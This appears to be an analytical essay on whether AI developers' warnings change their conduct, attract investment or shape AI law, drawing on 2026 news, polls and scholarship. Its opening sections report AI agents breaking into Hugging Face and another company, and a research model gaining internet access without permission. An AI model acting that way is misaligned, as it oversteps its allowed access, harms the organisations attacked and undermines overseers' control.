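Developers who worry about AI do not always act more cautiously. In January 2026, Amodei published an essay warning that humanity might lack the maturity for the power it was about to receive, as Quartz reported. In February, Anthropic loosened its main safety policy. It had previously promised to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its leaders gave no sign of being less worried about AI, so the change more plausibly came from fear of falling behind.

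In June, Anthropic was still calling for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The concern about automated research therefore predates the July attack, but the companies' best-documented pauses all came after it.

OpenAI disclosed that attack on 21 July and said the agents had broken into at least one company besides Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, yet he said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic's models had also acted outside their permitted limits during tests, in incidents Amodei calls similar but less severe. Anthropic reports in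 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted some outside security tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet without permission. It used the time to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October, though it announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its decision to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra also became public in September.

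The order of events suggests that the incidents triggered these pauses. Altman paused even though he had favoured acceleration. Amodei had warned of catastrophe for months without announcing a comparable delay. Fear of lawsuits and lost customers may also have contributed, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Attitudes may still have affected how the companies responded. A company that cared only about speed might have fixed the particular fault and carried on training, as people do after most software failures. The incidents also changed attitudes, since Amodei gives the July attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. An incident may have led to a pause both directly and by changing the minds of those in charge, and the public record does not let us separate the two effects.

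Anthropic's decision in November is a better test because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work has not progressed enough by January. More than 100 employees have moved from improving the models' abilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

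Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop a more capable successor (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Musk's approach does not restrict this use of new models. The wait gives researchers time to examine a model before its work can influence the next one.

These measures are small compared with the speed of the work they are meant to slow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A year at that doubled rate, with six weeks lost entirely, would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic is losing less than six weeks' work because smaller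 research projects continue, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, which also reports that the company had announced two new models on 9 November.

Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is reasonable for judging how far Anthropic could fall behind, but it is a poor guide to how much the delay slows AI overall, since rivals can keep going. Competition also seems to have limited what the company was willing to do alone. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build its successor, while Anthropic's own wait is less than 15 days.

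OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson from its September pause. It cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind. Altman had told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he doubted competitors would coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report that Devor mentions in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. Fisher and Severini identify a belief that helps explain this behaviour. People who are convinced that transformative AI is coming anyway feel pressure to build it first, so a developer can keep working on the technology because they sincerely fear it.

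The November delay is therefore the best evidence so far that caution can change a developer's conduct without an immediate incident. It is still weak evidence about the effect of attitudes alone, because the decision came only a few months after the summer's incidents and politicians had also been pressing the industry. On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together. Anthropic may have acted partly to show legislators that it could be trusted.

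### Publicity, or protection from competitors?

Some critics suspect that the calls for caution are advertising, since a company that warns its product could take over the internet is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed in June to sell shares to the public. When Amodei published his essay in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing its share sale. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the companies decide how to restrain themselves, and would object even if Amodei were sincere.

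Sceptics could also point to the stock market. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the training delay. One day's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay, because share prices respond to many things at once, but the rise makes the delay look less like an obvious financial sacrifice.

But publicity does not explain everything. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and the 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously gained no attention. Anthropic also already had the money from the share sale when the delay came.

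Another suspicion, which Andreessen raised in 2023, is that established companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. A shared limit on the pace of development would also favor whichever company is ahead, because nobody could overtake it. Amodei responds by pointing to laws that spare smaller firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some of their requirements only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. These exemptions only partly address the suspicion, because startups dispute that such thresholds free them from compliance costs.

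Some of what Amodei asks for would also burden Anthropic. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. A company seeking only protection from competitors would have little reason to support either position.

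A company's promises about its own conduct are a better guide to its intentions than the rules it recommends for everyone, and AI companies have a mixed record on such promises. They have let outside evaluators in, but thezvi thinks they have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's report on Anthropic shows that even partial access can produce information the public would not otherwise have. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi objects that he has not explained how the company would recognise that point. Anthropic had already withdrawn a more definite promise to pause in its February policy change.

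## Does talk of a singularity bring money into AI?

Critics who describe AI developers' warnings as advertising assume that talk of overwhelmingly powerful AI attracts investors. Such talk did attract money when today's leading AI companies were new and had nothing to sell, and some of their early backers cited the prospect of superintelligence as a reason for funding them. Its effect on the much larger sums that followed is harder to isolate, because later investors could also see products and customers.

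### How a promise becomes a commitment

The sociology of expectations studies how beliefs about future technologies change what people do now. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, made the field's central claim, that promises turn into requirements. He followed engineers working on membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases, and found that they seldom started from a problem. They wanted to know what Shell was planning, which programmes Japan was running and how far Californian companies had got, because they were afraid of being left behind. One engineer even took van Lente's research as a sign that membrane technology mattered.

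When researchers or a company promise that a technology will do something valuable, funders who believe them pay for the work, and specialists move into the field. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of how AI companies write about the future, credits *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) with showing that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, all of which make it more likely to come true. Rivals notice and start their own programmes, which the original promoters can then cite as proof that they were right. By this stage, a company or government that stays out has to explain why. Leaving is even harder, because it means writing off the money and admitting a mistake.

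An expectation is self-fulfilling when it attracts money and effort that help make it true. (A prediction can also defeat itself, as when a warning leads people to prevent what it foretells.) Computer chip manufacturers, for example, expected the capacity of chips to double about every two years and planned their research to keep up. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that the industry kept this pace from 1971 to 2014, even though its research became eighteen times less productive, by putting in vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad sees this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, since good ideas become harder to find. The finding also suggests that a shared expectation can keep progress going for decades if people are willing to spend more and more on it.

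Money cannot fulfil a promise that depends on the wrong technology. Van Lente also studied the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, in which European companies and governments spent heavily on an analogue system but abandoned it in 1993, after digital methods had overtaken it.

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before anyone has demonstrated a technology's practical value, when only hope can sustain investment. If they are right, talk of a singularity should have influenced the founding of AI companies more than their later growth.

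### What the promises themselves can show

Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman's sequence runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age.
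- He acknowledges risks without letting them change the forecast.
- He makes companies like his own seem necessary while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors.

Such essays could well appeal to investors. An investor who accepts that AGI is inevitable only has to decide which company to back, not whether to back AGI at all. Barkett does not deny that the essays may be signals to investors, but he thinks they also establish the companies as the rightful guides to humanity's future. He notes that two competitors with good reasons to sound different made the same case, and concludes that the position they share pushes them towards it.

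This reading of the two texts is plausible, but it is not evidence that anybody invested because of them. Barkett acknowledges that his method cannot establish how readers responded. The timing of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round is not evidence of an effect either. OpenAI announced the round on 2 October 2024, nine days after Altman published his essay, but newspapers had been reporting the negotiations since August.

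Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI has attracted record investment because its promises are so hard to check. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some indefinite date, whereas ordinary hype is about a product that will soon arrive and may disappoint. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, what people would use it for or how it would make money, so each investor can imagine a different success. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, are used to betting on this kind of uncertainty. In his account, warnings that AGI might end humanity also help attract investment, because they make the technology seem powerful and the people who give them seem responsible.

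His own examples partly contradict the idea that the predicted date keeps receding. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", or roughly the early 2030s, and Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In 2025 Demis Hassabis spoke of 2030. These forecasts are vague about what will arrive, but the dates have moved little in fourteen years, and people will soon be able to check them.

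A deeper problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves counts both optimism and alarm as hype, so it is hard to think of anything a developer could say about AGI that would count against the theory. He offers no comparison with companies that raised money without such talk. He also says the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter calling for a pause six days after Altman testified to the US Senate, but by his own dates the letter came first, on 22 March, and the testimony followed on 16 May. The error hardly affects his reading of the texts, but a claim about causes depends on getting the order of events right.

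To find out whether expectations move money, we need cases in which funders changed course, and some record of why.

### Earlier booms and collapses

British AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s after an unfavourable review. The Science Research Council, which paid for academic science, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. One reason he gave was that programs that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The council cut its support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few universities.

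Funding fell when people stopped believing the promise, as the theory would predict, but pessimism alone doesn't explain the decline. The methods of the time had the weakness Lighthill described, and the council may already have had doubts about the field when it commissioned an outside review.

According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should talk to journalists, the computer scientist James Hendler attributes the 1980s collapse of AI in the United States partly to cuts in government funding a decade earlier and partly to researchers' own choices. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were succeeding in industry, but AI researchers disowned them and turned to topics on which they had made less progress. If Hendler is right, having paying customers was not enough to protect the field.

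Japan's Fifth Generation project is the clearest case of governments funding AI in response to a rival's promise. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the project in 1982 as a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Western governments responded before they knew whether it would work. In 1983, a decade after the Lighthill report, Britain announced the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. The Japanese project cost around $400 million, less than the spending it prompted abroad.

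These governments had their own military and industrial reasons for wanting better computers, and officials who already favoured such programmes could cite Japan to argue for them. But given their timing and stated purpose, the Western programmes would very likely have looked different without the Japanese announcement.

The commitments did not last. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply in the late 1980s, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed as ordinary machines became cheaper and faster. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with working computers that few businesses wanted. A government with an annual budget can drop such commitments within a few years, even if promises may turn into requirements, as van Lente argued.

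### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

The people who funded the first AGI companies were often worried about superintelligence. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of self-improving AI, held yearly conferences called Singularity Summits from 2006, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, spoke at that year's summit and met Thiel through it. His venture fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.

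Two other early investors said they invested in DeepMind because of the danger from AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, wanted to influence the company's approach to safety. Elon Musk said he invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. Their money still helped an AGI company grow. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, when it had no significant product on the market.

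Fear of Google then helped create OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. OpenAI opened in December as a non-profit, with Musk, Thiel and others pledging $1 billion. Fisher and Severini describe this reasoning, in which a person who believes dangerous AI is inevitable feels obliged to build it.

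The talk brought in less money than the pledge suggested. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That was still enough to hire leading researchers and start work years before the company had anything to sell.

In these cases, unlike with the essays, we can trace the link between talk and funding, because we know who met whom, what they said they feared and what they then paid for. But the cases do not show that AI as a whole would have gone unfunded without such talk. Google was already building its own machine-learning group before it bought DeepMind, and it had commercial uses for the technology, such as search and advertising. Talk of superintelligence probably had more influence on which organisations led the field, and on their decision to aim for AGI, than on whether anyone would pay for machine learning.

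According to Thorstad, the singularity hypothesis also had a significant effect on philanthropy through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. He says it helped shift giving from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophe, including one caused by self-improving AI. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, so he has reason to regret the shift. Someone who gives the hypothesis even a modest chance of being true may welcome it, because the harm at stake would be so large.

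Donors who fund AI safety because of warnings about AI may help to bring the feared technology nearer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence how it handled the risks. Safety research can also improve products. Training models on people's judgements of their answers, a technique that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, came partly from work on alignment.

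### Masayoshi Son and SoftBank

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, has talked about the singularity more openly than any other major investor. In 2016 SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion. Early the next year Son told an industry conference that machines would far surpass human intelligence within about thirty years, and said this was why he was hurrying to gather and invest money. He was then raising the Vision Fund, which collected close to $100 billion from SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and others.

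His record shows that an investor's stated beliefs can be only loosely connected to his investments. Arm was a profitable business whose designs were in almost every smartphone, and SoftBank also justified the purchase by pointing to the growth of internet-connected devices. Much of the Vision Fund's money went to companies that had little to do with AI, including the office-rental firm WeWork, which later went bankrupt. The fund also sold its stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in 2019, before the company's value rose enormously. An investor guided mainly by the singularity would probably have kept Nvidia and put more of the fund into AI.

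By 2025 Son's investments matched his words more closely. SoftBank led a funding round that was to bring OpenAI up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest ever raised by a private technology start-up. It also became a leading partner in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on AI data centres in the United States. How much the partners build depends on electricity supply and local permission as well as finance. Son's belief may have made him willing to commit earlier and on a larger scale than others. But OpenAI had one of the most widely used products in the world by then, so other investors could decide to fund it without sharing his belief.

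### What odds would justify the outlay?

Investors can have reason to fund an attempt at a singularity even if they think it is unlikely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project costs $500 billion and will produce either AI worth $20 trillion or nothing. The investor breaks even if the chance of success is 2.5 per cent, which is $500 billion divided by $20 trillion. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher should expect a profit on average.

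That calculation unrealistically assumes that the investor keeps the entire prize. Competition would force prices down, giving customers much of the benefit, and governments would tax some of the rest. If *C* is the cost, *V* is the value of the prize and *s* is the share the investor captures, the break-even chance is *C* ÷ (*s* × *V*). An investor who captures a tenth of the value would receive $2 trillion if the investment succeeded, so the break-even chance is 25 per cent.

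A long wait would make the prize less valuable. If it arrives after ten years and the investor could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere, $2 trillion is worth only about $930 billion today. But the investor might also have less to lose, because the data centres could have an ordinary use. If renting them out after the project failed recovered $300 billion, only $200 billion would be at risk.

| Assumptions (illustrative) | Break-even chance |
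|---|---|
| Investor captures the whole prize at once | 2.5% |
| Investor captures a tenth at once | 25% |
| Investor captures a tenth after ten years, discounted at 8% a year | about 54% |
| Investor captures a tenth at once, and recovers $300 billion if the project fails | about 12% |

Talk has the most influence when an investor needs only a low probability of success to justify investing. A speech that raises the investor's estimate from 1 to 4 per cent reverses the decision in the first row and changes nothing in the others. Large prizes alone may therefore not explain large investments, and investors have good reason to care about how much of the value they can keep. The last row suggests why ordinary customers matter even to an investor hoping for superintelligence, since they roughly halve the probability the investor needs.

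The example can also show how an expectation fulfils itself. Suppose the project needs the full $500 billion, and ten investors have $50 billion each. If all of them join, the project has a 30 per cent chance of success, which would pay each investor a tenth of the $2 trillion, or $200 billion. Joining is then worth $60 billion on average and costs $50 billion. If any of them stays out, the project fails and the others lose their money. Each investor therefore does best to join if all the others will, and otherwise to stay out. A speech, an open letter or a presidential announcement could move the group from one outcome to the other by changing what investors expect of one another, even if they learned nothing from it about the technology.

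These calculations count only the investors' gains and losses. If the project also risked catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people who had no share in the gains, so an investment that made sense for the investors could still be terrible for everyone else.

### Would the money have come anyway?

The main rival explanation is that companies spend on AI because customers want it, and the timing supports this. Vinge was writing about the singularity in 1993, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil published a popular book about it in 2005. If talk were enough to attract investment, the money should have come then. Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI came in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted to use a language model.

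Some large investments came before the product. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had little revenue and said the money would support its work on AGI. Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the deal, since it sells computing power and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's machines. But the technology had not yet proved itself with customers, and Brown and Michael would expect promises to matter most at that stage.

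Much of the later spending also did not depend on convincing new investors that a singularity was coming, although the companies' managers may themselves believe that one is. In 2024, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each took in more cash from their existing operations than they spent on buildings and equipment, so they could pay for data centres without new shareholders. OpenAI, by contrast, had to raise money from others, which made its account of the future more important.

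In 2025 OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, around eighty times its 2024 revenue, which press reports put at about $3.7 billion. Expected revenue might explain such a price, though current revenue cannot. If sales grew tenfold in a few years, the same valuation would be eight times revenue, which is not unusual for a successful software company. Investors who made that calculation were optimistic about demand and may have had no opinion on superintelligence.

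The two explanations are hard to separate because investors tend to translate AGI into profits. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, expecting AGI is almost the same as expecting a very profitable company. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes the resulting loop, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes more capable AI possible, and the expected productivity gains justify further finance. If the gains don't arrive within the time investors have allowed, the spending leaves those investors exposed. Herrera does not test this framework on data, but it suggests that if spending continued for years after revenue had disappointed, this would be good evidence that some larger belief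 was sustaining it.

Economists have looked for such beliefs in the prices of financial assets. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that both hopes and fears about transformative AI should push up long-term interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die. When they first made this argument in early 2023, long-term rates adjusted for inflation were low, so they inferred that markets as a whole did not expect AI to transform the world within the next few decades. Later increases in rates would not prove the opposite, because government borrowing and central banks also affect rates. Bond prices also don't show what the small group of people funding OpenAI believed.

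Fear of a singularity may also raise the share prices of AI companies. In *Hedging the AI Singularity*, Andrew Chen models people who worry that advanced AI will take away their livelihoods. They can partly insure themselves by owning shares in AI companies, which would rise in value if that happened. They would pay more for those shares than the expected profits justify, as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The model shows that this could happen, but not that it explains actual prices. If it does, people who dread a singularity are making it cheaper for AI companies to raise money.

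## Do public attitudes change AI law?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more firmly, but Congress had passed no general AI law by the November 2026 elections. Some states have passed their own laws, though the best known are weaker than their sponsors first proposed. The public has been on the winning side mainly in defending those state laws against federal efforts to block them, and it had powerful allies in those disputes.

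### When opinion becomes policy

Legislators have most reason to follow public opinion when voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject stayed technical and obscure, because politicians relied on managers' expertise and few voters would notice the result. That advantage shrank once the public took an interest. Much of AI law is similarly obscure. It deals with computing thresholds and audit standards, and many of the people who understand them work for AI companies.

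Organised interests also influence policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), probably the best-known study of whose opinions US policy follows, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years, estimated its support among middle-income and affluent people, and scored the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion predicted policy moderately well on its own, but its effect fell almost to zero once the model included affluent opinion and interest-group positions, which each had a substantial effect. The government adopted about 45 per cent of proposals that four in five affluent people supported, compared with 18 per cent of those that only one in five supported.

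In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that affluent and middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. These results make it hard to maintain that ordinary opinion counts for nothing. But they do not refute the findings about interest groups or that popular changes often fail, since even proposals with 80 per cent support became policy less than half the time.

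Competition between parties can make up for weak pressure from voters. If one party does not take a popular position, the other has a reason to, but once both have taken it, voters cannot use it to choose between them. Politicians can also influence voters. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters often pick a politician first and adopt that politician's policies afterwards. When a party's voters agree with its AI policy, the party may have persuaded them.

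### What people want when they have to trade

The AI Policy Institute asked American voters to choose between whole approaches to regulation, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to weigh individual features of regulation against each other. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults for Lundgren and Tallberg's survey in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. The participants were in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

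Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose the one they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks of each. With this method, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

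Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (roughly 56 per cent of the time against 44). Their preferences for government over companies, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so most respondents seem to have preferred some regulation to none.

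The 12-point gap is far smaller than the one in Fox News' May poll, where 80 per cent of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The two figures measure different things, because someone who cares about safety might still choose an innovation proposal for its other features. But the experiment suggests that many people in that 80 per cent would accept less safety to get something else they want.

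The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans also preferred government control to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves.

Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences, but people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Political views may matter more in some countries than the pooled result suggests. In a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*).

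Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents (those with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job) with everyone else. Elites put somewhat less weight on safety but still preferred it, and they favoured government control more strongly. Since both groups lean the same way, the dispute over whether policy follows the rich or people on middle incomes matters less for AI than for, say, taxes. If US law departs from what both groups want, organised interests and the difficulty of passing any law are more likely reasons.

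Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which emphasizes innovation and letting companies lead, does not match what Americans prefer. Their experiment cannot show whether politicians lose support over this mismatch, because respondents did not have to rank AI against other issues or choose a candidate.

### The federal record

President Trump has resisted binding limits on how companies develop powerful models. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of such models to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans in Congress then tried to override state AI laws.

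Congress has more than once rejected attempts to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed in December. In an executive order, Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the White House still needed Congress. In March 2026 it published a framework that called for preemption, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Congress had not passed a preemption law by the midterms.

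The outcome matched public opinion, since few voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey favoured preemption. But the ten-year ban was a small part of a very long budget bill, so few voters were probably following it. Its more active opponents were state attorneys general and governors of both parties, who objected to losing their powers, and child-safety groups and musicians, who feared losing protections states had given them. The episode fits Gilens and Page's account, in which organised groups decide the outcome and the public sometimes agrees with the winners.

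In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Axios. But on 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name somebody to oversee it. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

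Voters had asked for outside checks on AI companies, but most of those in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted the checks to be compulsory. The accord is also hard to attribute to voters, because it came not only five weeks before an election but two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei and Sam Altman had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the companies conceded little they had not offered.

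### The money in the midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. They spent the money through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates.

Leading the Future, the larger network when it started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). These donors have money at stake because Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026),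 and OpenAI would have to comply with whatever rules the states adopt.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter oversight. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more careful company. It would spend less than some rivals to comply with rules that resemble its existing practice.

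Anthropic gave its money to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis by Sledge (2026) for The Intercept. Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic therefore did not pay for the campaign advertisements directly, though its gift may have freed other donors' money for them.

The figure of $50.7 million for the two networks' spending on primaries, the contests in which parties choose their candidates, also comes from Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission records. Totals for the whole campaign depend on what people count. Stan reports that the writer Molly White's tracker puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54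 million for Leading the Future, or about $117 million together, but the $63 million figure comes from Public First itself.

Of the $50.7 million, $21.3 million went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in New York City and lost in June. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

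Bores's defeat is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent more lost. Leading the Future was on the winning side, but so many OpenAI employees objected to its part in the race that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

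Both networks mostly avoided talking about AI. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 on advertisements about whatever mattered to local voters. One of its first advertisements, supporting the Texas Republican Chris Gober, mentioned American technology investment but not AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First's television and digital advertisements also largely left AI out (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). It seems neither side expected AI to win many votes. If Culpepper is right, the industry also had a good reason to keep public attention off AI.

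Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception came in the final weeks, when two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Stan, Politico and TechCrunch (as relayed by UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*) all report that figure, while NDTV Profit reports a lower one, more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

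Leading the Future could still claim that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of the 41 ran in safe seats, so their victories are poor evidence that its money or message worked.

### What voters said about AI

Most voters called AI data centres important to their vote, but almost none called them the most important issue. In NBC News' exit poll, 23 per cent said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent said they were a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) treats this majority as evidence that the issue mattered a great deal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, points instead to polls that made people choose or rank issues, as does Brent Buchanan, a Republican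 pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What voters had to do | Result for AI or data centres | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Rate data centres as a factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| NBC News, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name the issue that mattered most to their vote for Congress | under 1% | Cato Institute |
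| Gallup | Rank 11 issues | 10th | Cato Institute |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1%, last place | Mills |

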